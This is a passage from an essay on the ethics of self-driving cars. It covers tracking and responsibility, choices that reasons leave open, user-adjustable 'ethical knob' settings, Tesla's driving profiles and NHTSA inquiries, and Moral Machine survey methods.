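Veluwenkamp thinks defenders of the framework could respond in three ways. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then they would have to reject moral theories that many philosophers and other people accept. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are mental states, but then they would have to justify the framework without support from theories of responsibility. Or they could give up the idea that tracking helps to identify who is responsible. The car would then simply have to respond to whatever good reasons there are, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp finds this third option the most plausible, and that seems right, because a car can respond to a cyclist's safety without making the cyclist responsible for how it drives.

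Baum and colleagues offer another reply, designed for AI agents that carry out tasks for someone. In their example, a research-group leader delegates her correspondence to such an agent. She has a reason to keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to her institution, and a reason to make time for certain students because she supervises them. Even if these reasons rest on principles that apply to everyone, they apply to the AI agent through her roles, so they are hers. Baum and colleagues accept that their account covers only cases where someone has such a role. It fits self-driving cars badly, because human drivers have duties as drivers, but a passenger reading email in the back of a robotaxi may have no comparable role.

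Even if every reason were agent-neutral, designers would still have to decide whose interests count. A cyclist's fear can be a reason for everybody, but it is still a fact about the cyclist. Utilitarians, who think that all moral reasons are shared, still have to decide whether the happiness of animals and people not yet born matters. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution therefore removes the question of whose *reasons* a car tracks, but not the question of whose *interests* give rise to those reasons.

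### When reasons do not single out an option

Kozlovski raises a further problem, which the paper calls reasons underdetermination. Even if designers know all the relevant reasons, those reasons sometimes show that several options are acceptable without showing that one is best or that they are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people are in this position most of the time. His example is someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

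The usual test for such cases is to improve one option slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes it this way. Suppose A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If A and B were equal, A+ would be better than B. So if A+ isn't better than B, A and B aren't equal. For example, a small pay rise would improve the legal career without necessarily making it better than the musical one.

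Suppose the commuter's road has a broken line instead of a double one, so the law allows the car to pass. The car can overtake now, which saves her two minutes but makes the cyclist uneasy for a few seconds, or it can hang well back until the road widens. A careful, well-informed judge might find neither option better. Now suppose overtaking would save two minutes and five seconds, which is certainly better than saving two minutes. If the original options were exactly equal, the extra five seconds should make overtaking the better option, but it seems odd that they would.

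Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. One option may be better although nobody can tell which, or "better" may be too vague for there to be an answer. Ruth Chang thinks such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If the problem is only ignorance, more research might help, but a car on the road still has to act in the meantime.

An ordinary planning system can't recognise these cases. Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that standard planners combine safety, comfort, progress and other aims into a single weighted score, and the car takes the path that scores best. If overtaking and waiting both score 70, saving five more seconds might raise overtaking to 70.1, and the car overtakes. The method can only rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang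 notes that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

Kozlovski finds that existing proposals for tracking don't solve this. Restricting the car to normative reasons doesn't help, because those are often the reasons that leave the choice open. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car should respond to a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel because she feels like driving, and the car takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. That is sensible when safety is clearly at stake. But Kozlovski thinks the approach requires giving every reason a numerical value, which may mean inventing a unit of measurement.

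Underdetermination also makes the tracking condition easier to satisfy than it looks. Two cars could both respond to every relevant reason, yet when those reasons don't settle whether to overtake a cyclist, one could always overtake and the other always wait. A manufacturer could therefore decide every close call across its fleet in favour of its passengers and against cyclists, without ignoring any reason that concerns cyclists.

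Somebody therefore has to settle these cases, and Kozlovski describes two ways of doing so. Those who blame vagueness can stipulate a more precise standard, for example by defining exactly what counts as considerate driving. Chang holds that a person can instead commit herself to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski leaves open whether either method would suit an AI system. Chang's seems better suited to careers than to overtaking, because a commuter can't accept unease on a cyclist's behalf in the way that a musician can commit herself to the clarinet. A commitment about overtaking has to come from someone with authority over both the commuter and the cyclist, which again raises the question of whose values count.

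**Tracing.** Underdetermination also makes it harder for anyone to answer for what the car does. Kozlovski imagines an AI meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear because bananas are creamy. When the user points out that pears are sweet, the planner agrees but still recommends the banana. Its reason is true but doesn't explain why creaminess should outweigh sweetness. Similarly, an engineer who says that a car overtook "to save two minutes" hasn't explained why saving time should outweigh the benefit to the cyclist of waiting. Her answer may show that the car didn't act on a bad reason, which may be enough to decide whether anyone deserves blame. But it doesn't justify the choice or show that the value judgement behind it was hers. For that, she would need to know how the company settles such cases and who decided to settle them that way.

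Some theorists think AI systems should make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle a choice. That might work for software that advises doctors, although Kozlovski warns that it could make a system almost useless if such cases are common. A self-driving car in motion can't avoid choosing, because staying behind a cyclist is also a choice.

### Norms for a role

Traffic law already settles many choices that reasons leave open, such as which of two cars goes first at a junction. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that AI systems in general should follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. For example, an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and self-driving cars "should follow the rules of the road".

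Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first argue that preferences are a weak target because they change over time, depend on context, and come from deeper values and reasons. People may also have no preference between two options without finding them equal, as with the overtaking car. Adding up preferences across people makes this worse, because someone has to compare what different people gain and lose. Giving the system a role narrows the question, since the people negotiating only have to agree on what a car may and may not do, not rank every possible state of the world. The researchers add that developers already work partly in this way. Companies that pay people to rate a chatbot's answers usually ask whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether the rater personally likes it.

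The proposal also gives weight to people whom a majority might override. In one example, most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto. Cyclists might also have a veto over vehicles passing them within a certain distance, however many drivers wanted to allow it.

The parties may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can use standards that people *would* agree to, and that where a system barely affects outsiders, each person can have their own standards. The first reply leaves someone to guess what cyclists would accept, as the specialists did in Suryana and colleagues' interviews. The second works for the temperature inside the car but not for overtaking, which always affects outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' best point is that people who can't agree on a minimum passing distance are even less likely to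 agree on how to weigh everyone's preferences about everything.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection, that if the people negotiating hold bad values, the result may simply reflect those values and make them seem legitimate. In a town where most people think bicycles don't belong on the road, the agreed standard for passing them might be dangerous. They would instead set a minimum standard that no negotiation can lower. A system should be competent at its task, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and people's differing values should shape its behaviour only above that minimum.

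This is a serious objection to actual bargaining, where the stronger side can press its advantage. It has less force against the more demanding version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, in which a standard must be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. A cyclist could reasonably reject a standard that allowed cars to run cyclists off the road. The floor also leaves much of the problem unsolved. A fixed requirement to obey the law would keep the commuter's car behind the double line, but it doesn't determine how much room the car should leave the cyclist where the line is broken and the law sets no minimum distance.

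## Letting passengers or owners choose

Where the law doesn't say how much room to leave a cyclist, a manufacturer could let the person in the car decide. That person would choose a driving style, and the car would follow their values instead of the engineers'. This option is attractive because people disagree about ethics, carmakers have no special authority to settle the disagreement, and human drivers have always made these decisions for themselves.

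### The car as a moral proxy

The philosopher Jason Millar begins his argument for user choice with the implanted defibrillator, which shocks a patient's failing heart back into rhythm. If left on, the device will try to resuscitate a dying patient, so choosing whether to switch it off is a moral decision. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy, by analogy with a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. His dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, applies the norms for human proxies to the design of machines.

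Until the later twentieth century, doctors often made very personal decisions for their patients and sometimes lied to them on principle. Doctors now need informed consent, which means patients must understand the choice, make it freely, have a reasonably full set of options, and be able to change their minds. Millar concludes that patients should control the settings of their own devices.

Millar then imagines Steve, whose self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can't stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If engineers programmed it to protect Steve, it acts as their proxy, although Steve may believe that he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar thinks this is paternalistic even if Steve would have chosen the same thing, because nobody asked him. He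 argues that designers should explain the choice to Steve and let him make it, since his life is at stake and not the manufacturer's. He also distrusts default settings, because people can't consent to a default they don't know about.

This is a good argument against letting the manufacturer decide, but it doesn't account for the child. A patient who switches off her defibrillator risks only her own life, while Steve's setting also determines whether the child lives. Steve's consent can justify giving up his own life, but not the child's.

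Bracanović makes a similar objection in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, using Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means. A customer can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that the customer's car won't hit a truck. The medical analogy therefore supports letting Steve put the child first, but does little to support letting him put himself first. If his daughter is in the passenger seat, even putting the child first is no longer his choice alone.

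### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, work out how such a control might function. In its simplest form, it has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, everyone counts equally, so the car minimises the number of deaths. The knob makes no difference when the passengers are safe. For example, if the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it hits the one passer-by.

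Real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Its position, x, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of the passenger's life, and the life of a person outside the car has a weight of 1 − x. At 0.6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the passenger values her own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's. The car then compares two costs:

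- **Cost of swerving** = x × the chance that swerving kills the passenger
- **Cost of staying on course** = (1 − x) × the chance that staying on course kills the pedestrian

It chooses whichever cost is lower.

| Knob setting (x) | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that staying on course kills the pedestrian | Cost of swerving | Cost of staying on course | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
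| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | stays on course |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | stays on course |

When the pedestrian faces a 70% risk, a mild preference for the passenger is enough to change what the car does. At a setting of 0.95, the car will kill a pedestrian with certainty to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this.

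The number of people also affects the car's decision. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the figures of 0.30 and 0.36 become 1.2 and 0.72, and a car that would have swerved stays on course. A full car can therefore be more dangerous to pedestrians than a car with one occupant at the same setting.

The knob also leaves some moral choices to the designers. Suppose that staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. A car that minimises expected deaths stays on course, because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.8. A car that follows a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which protects whoever would be worst off, swerves because nobody then faces a risk above 60%.

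Contissa and colleagues find the Rawlsian answer counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people she was would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5% chance if it didn't. This is a strong objection, but the knob has no setting for a passenger who still prefers the Rawlsian rule.

### What the knob does to liability

The knob also changes who is legally responsible. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse people who cause harm to escape a serious danger that they didn't create and couldn't otherwise avoid, if the harm is proportionate. A driver who saves herself at a pedestrian's expense may be able to use this defence, but a programmer probably can't, because he is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues think that no legal system could justify programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

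With a knob, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice, so the defence might apply again. The passenger could escape punishment but still have to pay compensation. Insurers would presumably charge more for egoistic settings. The manufacturer would share liability if the knob allowed an illegal choice. Contissa and colleagues credit this point to the philosopher Patrick Lin, whose article *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014) was an early criticism of adjustable ethics settings.

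The weak point is that the passenger chooses before the crash. A driver who stays on course and hits several people can say that she only failed to act. Contissa and colleagues accept that a passenger with a knob can't say this, because she chose the car's behaviour. But if choosing in advance removes that excuse, it's hard to see why she should keep the excuse of necessity, since she was in no danger when she set the knob. They answer that her life is at stake in the crash, and that she foresaw this when she chose.

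They themselves have doubts about extreme settings. If a passenger values her life 99 times as much as a stranger's, her car will kill a stranger for certain to avoid a 2% risk to her own life. They leave it to legislators and courts to decide how much selfishness to allow.

### Why everyone might want a compulsory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that people would be safer if the government required the same impartial setting in every car. They reasoned that free choice creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off.

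Suppose the commuter and her neighbour both own automated cars, and each can choose an impartial or a self-protective setting. The numbers below are invented, and show each person's risk of death per million trips:

| | Neighbour chooses impartial | Neighbour chooses self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Commuter chooses impartial** | Commuter 2, neighbour 2 | Commuter 4, neighbour 1 |
| **Commuter chooses self-protective** | Commuter 1, neighbour 4 | Commuter 3, neighbour 3 |

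If the neighbour chooses the impartial setting, the commuter can cut her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing the self-protective one. If he chooses self-protective, she can cut it from 4 to 3 by doing the same. She is safer with the self-protective setting whatever he does, and the same is true for him. But when both choose it, each has a risk of 3, whereas each would have a risk of 2 if both chose impartial. A promise to be impartial wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

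Gogoll and Müller argue, in Bracanović's summary, that even people who start with a moral setting will eventually notice that selfish people are taking advantage of them, and switch. They therefore want a government standard that binds manufacturers directly, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Leaving the setting to manufacturers wouldn't solve the problem. Contissa and colleagues point out that passengers choose which car to buy or rent, so the market would favour cars that protect passengers.

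Gogoll and Müller also use an example to show where the benefit of cooperation comes from, which Pan (2022) sets out in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper. Three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other. Suppose a crash will kill everyone in one of the cars, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides which. If both cars are selfish, two people die half the time and one person dies the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths. If both are impartial, only the person travelling alone dies. Someone who doesn't know which seat she will have therefore has a one-in-two chance of dying with selfish cars and a one-in-three chance with impartial ones.

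The benefit disappears if each car holds one person, because one person dies under either rule. Impartial settings save lives only if the numbers of people or the sizes of the risks are unequal, as when a car kills a pedestrian to avoid a 10% risk to its passenger. The strength of the case for them therefore depends on how often crashes are unequal in this way, which the game can't show.

### Testing the assumptions

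The table assumes that people care only about their own safety. Whatever the neighbour does, choosing the impartial setting raises the commuter's own risk by 1 and lowers his by 2. If she gives his life more than half the weight of her own, she will prefer the impartial setting, and he will too if he values her life the same way. With these numbers, the dilemma arises only among fairly selfish people. A defender of compulsory settings can reply that a law shouldn't depend on everyone being decent, and that a few selfish drivers can do a lot of harm.

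The prisoner's dilemma argument also assumes that everyone at risk has a setting to choose, but pedestrians and cyclists don't. If every car owner in town chose to protect herself, the owners would at least gain something from their own settings, while a child on the pavement would only face more risk. Leaving pedestrians and cyclists out of the game therefore makes free choice look better than it is. Shifting serious risk onto pedestrians would be wrong even if every car owner benefited, so the objection to self-protective settings doesn't depend on a prisoner's dilemma.

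Bracanović accepts Gogoll and Müller's criticism of personal settings but also rejects compulsory ones, because they would still sacrifice some people for others and the state would be making a moral decision that individuals ought to make for themselves. Bracanović also has the utilitarian worry that people might be anxious around cars with rules for choosing whom to kill. Similarly, people would be afraid to visit hospitals known to kill healthy visitors and share out their organs, even though this could save more lives. Bracanović therefore recommends cars with no rules for choosing one life over another.

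If a car simply brakes in its lane, its designers don't have to rank lives by age or number, but they still have to choose how to distribute risk. Braking in lane puts somebody at more risk than braking and steering would. The designers also distribute risk long before any crash, when they decide how fast the car goes past a school.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

The best-known evidence on whether people would choose selfishly comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016). Between June and November 2015, the researchers ran six online surveys of 182 to 451 US residents each. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, paid them 25 cents each, and excluded those who failed a simple attention check, typically about 10%.

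In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save, and averaged only 23% when it would save just one.

But many didn't want to own a car that minimised deaths. When participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. Programming that killed the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points when they judged how moral it was, 50 when they chose for other people's cars, and 33 when they chose what to buy themselves.

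Participants also tended to oppose a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths. Their average support for one was below the midpoint of the scale, even when they imagined riding alone and saving ten pedestrians. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded from this that regulation might be necessary to stop everyone choosing self-protection, but that it could increase deaths if it kept people in more dangerous human-driven cars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers cause 10 deaths in a given period, a fleet of self-protective automated cars would cause 3, and an impartial fleet would cause 2. If half of drivers switch to self-protective cars, there are 6.5 deaths. If a law requires impartial cars and only a quarter of drivers switch, there are 8, even though impartial cars are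 safer.

The surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The participants were not a representative sample, and almost none of them had used the product they were asked about. The scenarios also treated a passenger's death or survival as certain. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap in buying intentions reflected opinion at the beginning of a public debate and might not last.

In a later study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants drove a virtual car towards groups of human figures and generally spared as many as they could. This fits the moral judgements in the surveys but doesn't test what people would buy. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of respondents said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves, which suggests that selfish settings would be popular.

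According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), by contrast, the 2016 results show that people who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred to buy the one that minimised deaths. People preferred the self-protective car only when they imagined someone else on board with them. Since the average car carries fewer than 1.5 people, the dilemma may be less severe than its reputation suggests. It may also stem more from love of family than from selfishness, though the risk to pedestrians is the same either way.

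The surveys are more useful as a warning about measurement. The same person can sincerely approve of cars that minimise deaths, want her neighbours to buy them, buy a different kind herself, and oppose a law that would make everyone buy the first kind. This isn't irrational, because as a customer she decides about one car and takes other people's cars as given, while as a citizen she decides about all of them at once. A carmaker that studies sales learns what she wants as a customer, while a survey of moral opinions, such as the later and much larger Moral Machine, gets closer to what she thinks as a citizen.

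Her answer as a citizen seems the better guide to how cars should treat people outside them, because it takes those people into account. But she also opposes the law as a citizen, so even if people are asked to think like citizens, someone still has to decide which of their answers counts.

### Driving styles on sale

Some automated cars offer settings that come into play far more often than a choice between two deaths, though no carmaker sells an ethical knob. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2015 chapter, describes how Google programmed its self-driving cars to exceed the speed limit when the operator told them to. Tesla later offered three driving styles in a test version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system: Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs, Average and Assertive let the car make illegal rolling stops.

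In October 2025 Tesla added a slower driving profile, Sloth, and a faster one, Mad Max. According to the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile now means a higher maximum speed. *Feds probe Tesla about its "Mad Max" mode* quotes the company's pitch: "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." It also reports that Tesla tested a Mad Max mode in 2018 and dropped it after an outcry.

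Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of its US owner's manual, lists five profiles in 2026:

- **Sloth** drives under the speed limit.
- **Chill** uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible.
- **Standard** drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic.
- **Hurry** drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- **Mad Max** drives faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes.

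None of these descriptions mentions cyclists or how much room to leave them. The car bases its speed on the driver's choice, posted limits, the speed of surrounding traffic and past data from other Teslas, so a driver who picks Standard is partly letting other drivers, including those who speed, decide how fast to go.

The default is Sloth, and the car remembers any other profile the driver picks. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) dates this slower default for new owners to January 2026. Millar worries about defaults that users don't know about, but this one at least favours people outside the car, because a driver has to choose to go faster.

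The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max mode within weeks of its release. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic safety laws. This makes the driver answerable for the choice, but it doesn't settle whether a company should offer a faster mode. If Lin is right about settings that allow illegal choices, the company shares the blame.

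That same month, NHTSA had also opened a broader investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged. It covered about 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports described cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, but didn't show that the faster profiles were to blame.

In December the agency followed up with a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which asked Tesla, among other things, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. This is a sensible test of the agency's own position, because a driver can't fairly be held responsible for a manoeuvre that the car begins without enough warning for her to stop it.

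*Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports on tests by a Belgian road-safety group. Tesla's system broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels, and it tried to pass cyclists where the law forbids it.

The available choices also depend on the country. When The Driven tested an Australian version in June 2026, it listed Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry, but not Mad Max. One version of Tesla's manual describes a speed offset and a requirement that drivers watch a video and pass a short quiz before using the system. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after German objections that the old name was misleading. Tesla kept the old name in the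 United States.

Holding the driver responsible works only when there is a driver. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones. The agency's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four reports and no crashes. NHTSA will use the review to decide whether to open a full investigation. If the allegation is true, Tesla will have to answer for the speeding, because nobody in the car is driving it.

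### Which choices belong to the passenger

The commuter should be able to choose some things without asking anyone. A useful test is whether a person outside the car would have a good reason to object:

| Setting | What the passenger gains | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and music | Comfort | Almost nobody |
| Route | Time or a better view | People on the streets it uses, such as children near a school |
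| Where to stop | A shorter walk | Cyclists, if the car blocks their lane |
| Speed and lane changes | Time | Everyone nearby |
| Room when passing a cyclist | Time | The cyclist, and perhaps oncoming traffic |
| Weight of her own life in a crash | Safety | Anyone the car might hit |

Few settings affect only the passenger. Most routes are harmless, but if thousands of cars take the same short cut past a school, the people who live nearby have reason to complain, even though no single passenger did much wrong.

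Which way a passenger turns the control also matters. Other people have far less reason to object if she leaves a cyclist more room than the car requires, or accepts more risk to protect a stranger. Caution can still cause problems, such as when a car in a very slow mode follows a cyclist closely for several minutes.

This suggests a compromise between Millar and the defenders of a compulsory setting, in which the ethical knob could turn only from impartial to altruistic. Steve could choose to save the child, but no passenger could choose to value her own life above a stranger's. The prisoner's dilemma would disappear because nobody could pick the self-protective setting. The state also wouldn't have to impose the same ethics on everyone. The compromise might still put off buyers who want a car that protects their families first, and even the altruistic settings would need limits when children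 are on board.

Everyday driving could work the same way. The commuter could ask her car to give cyclists more room than some minimum, but never less. She has no more authority than any other road user to set that minimum, and the way she drives is poor evidence of what it should be.

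## Surveying a society and combining its answers

If no single road user has the authority to set a minimum passing distance, a designer could ask everybody and turn the answers into one rule. To do this, the designer must make the three decisions Baum describes: whose answers count, how to find out what people value, and how to combine the results. The largest attempt so far concerned crashes in which someone is bound to die.

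### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website, launched in June 2016, where anyone could choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one scenario, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and couldn't leave the choice to chance or answer that both groups mattered equally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reported 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

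Visitors judged 13 scenarios at a time. The software made one of them entirely at random and drew the rest from about 26 million possibilities, which varied nine factors:

- whether the victims were people or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

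To measure how much each factor mattered, the researchers compared how often people spared characters with and without a given feature, averaging over everything else. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points, meaning that people spared the younger group in about three out of four choices.

The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status and people who were crossing legally. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. Nearly half a million visitors also described themselves in a survey. None of the six characteristics the researchers examined, such as age, income or religious belief, reversed any of the preferences.

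Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar answers, which produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Examples | How its answers stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Stronger preference for people over pets than in the Southern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preferences for the young and for people of high status |
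| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories once under French rule | Stronger preferences for the young, women, the fit and people of high status; weaker preference for people over pets |

People in poorer countries with weaker rule of law were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries more strongly favoured sparing high-status characters. A car that followed local answers would therefore protect poor pedestrians least in the most unequal countries.

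Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks even when they overrule it, because people who reject the ethical rules a car follows may refuse to buy it or tolerate it on the road. They expected a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed children. They didn't propose to program cars with these results, but suggested the more modest use of forecasting public reaction, and they warned that even the forecast might fail once real people had died.

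### Volunteers and populations

Participants in the Moral Machine were self-selected. Awad and colleagues thought their sample was probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them early. Such a sample represents future passengers better than pedestrians.

The mix of people in a sample can change which answer has a majority. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether a car may cross a double line to give a cyclist more room. Group X supplies 800 of them, and 60% of those are in favour. Group Y supplies the other 200, and 30% of those are in favour. In total, 540 people, or 54%, are in favour. But if the population is half X and half Y, weighting the two groups equally lowers the figure to 45%.

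The usual repair is to reweight the answers, dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the respondents:

| Group | Share of respondents | Share of population | In favour | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0.625 |
| Y | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.5 |

This gives the right answer of 45%, but because 200 people now account for half the result, the 1,000 weighted answers are only about as precise as 640 answers from a balanced sample.

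Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who answered resemble those who didn't. If Y is people over 70, the ones who play an online game about car crashes may be unusual. Suppose half of all people over 70 are in favour, but only 30% of those who play the game are. The true overall figure is then 55%, and the correction has made a nearly accurate estimate much worse.

Awad and colleagues ran a reweighting check and pointed out that their clusters matched cultural groupings that earlier researchers had found by other means. This is decent evidence that the differences between countries are real, but much weaker evidence that the percentages within any one country are right.

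Choosing a population to match means choosing a reference group, and no statistical method can determine that choice. Among the 130 countries, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a global average that counts every respondent equally gives one country more than 4,000 times the influence of another. A designer could instead weight countries by population or count each country once. For a passing distance in one town, the population might be its residents or everyone who uses its roads, including commuters from ten miles away.

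### When people can choose equality

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that participants in the Moral Machine favored unequal treatment because they had no option to treat people equally. The study recruited about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population. Half had to say which group a car should kill, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment chose it.

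In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option because "treat equally" is a pleasant phrase and the other options contained the word "kill". In the new wording, the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was jaywalking, where 53.1% preferred to spare the people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred to allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered who the people were.

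Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), answered that wording still mattered. Support for equality on half the questions had fallen by 16 to 27 points between the first study and the second. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after making their 13 decisions, had used sliders to set how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Visitors still most often favoured people over pets, more lives, the young and those crossing legally, but the most common setting was equality for sex, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians.

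The only clear conflict was over social status. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios, but when asked directly they wanted status to make no difference. The forced choices apparently reflected a bias that people would reject.

The sliders are a useful check, but they don't settle the dispute. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the forced choices they had just made, and that starting point may have influenced where they left it. The slider answers also came from the same volunteers as the forced choices.

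Engineers also need more than a principle of equal treatment to decide what to build. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ignoring personal features only rules out some ways of deciding. The car still needs a second rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two kinds of victim. They offered 102 participants each of these rules as the third option. Participants chose it 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

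They chose an impartial rule in 90% of the answers about sex and 74% of those about status, but only 41% of those about age. The results on age now look like this:

| Study | What people could choose | Result on age |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, scenarios | Spare one group or the other | Younger group spared about three times in four |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Also "treat equally" | 77% chose equality |
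| Bigman and Gray, second study | Also decide without considering personal features | 61% chose to ignore age |
| Awad and colleagues, sliders | Any position between young and old | Most common setting favoured the young |
| Paulo and colleagues | Also an impartial rule that names what the car does | 41% chose the impartial rule |

A sample of 102 people is too small to overturn the larger studies, but it shows a clear trend. The more concretely the researchers described equal treatment of children and the elderly, the fewer people wanted it. A designer could find a majority for either policy by choosing the wording. By contrast, people reject sex discrimination under every wording that gives them the option, so a survey can support a rule against it with some confidence.

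### Passenger, pedestrian or onlooker

A person may answer differently as a passenger than as a pedestrian. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* by putting 184 people into virtual reality as a car's passenger, a pedestrian in its path or an observer. Each person saw a car that could veer either way and chose the more acceptable outcome.

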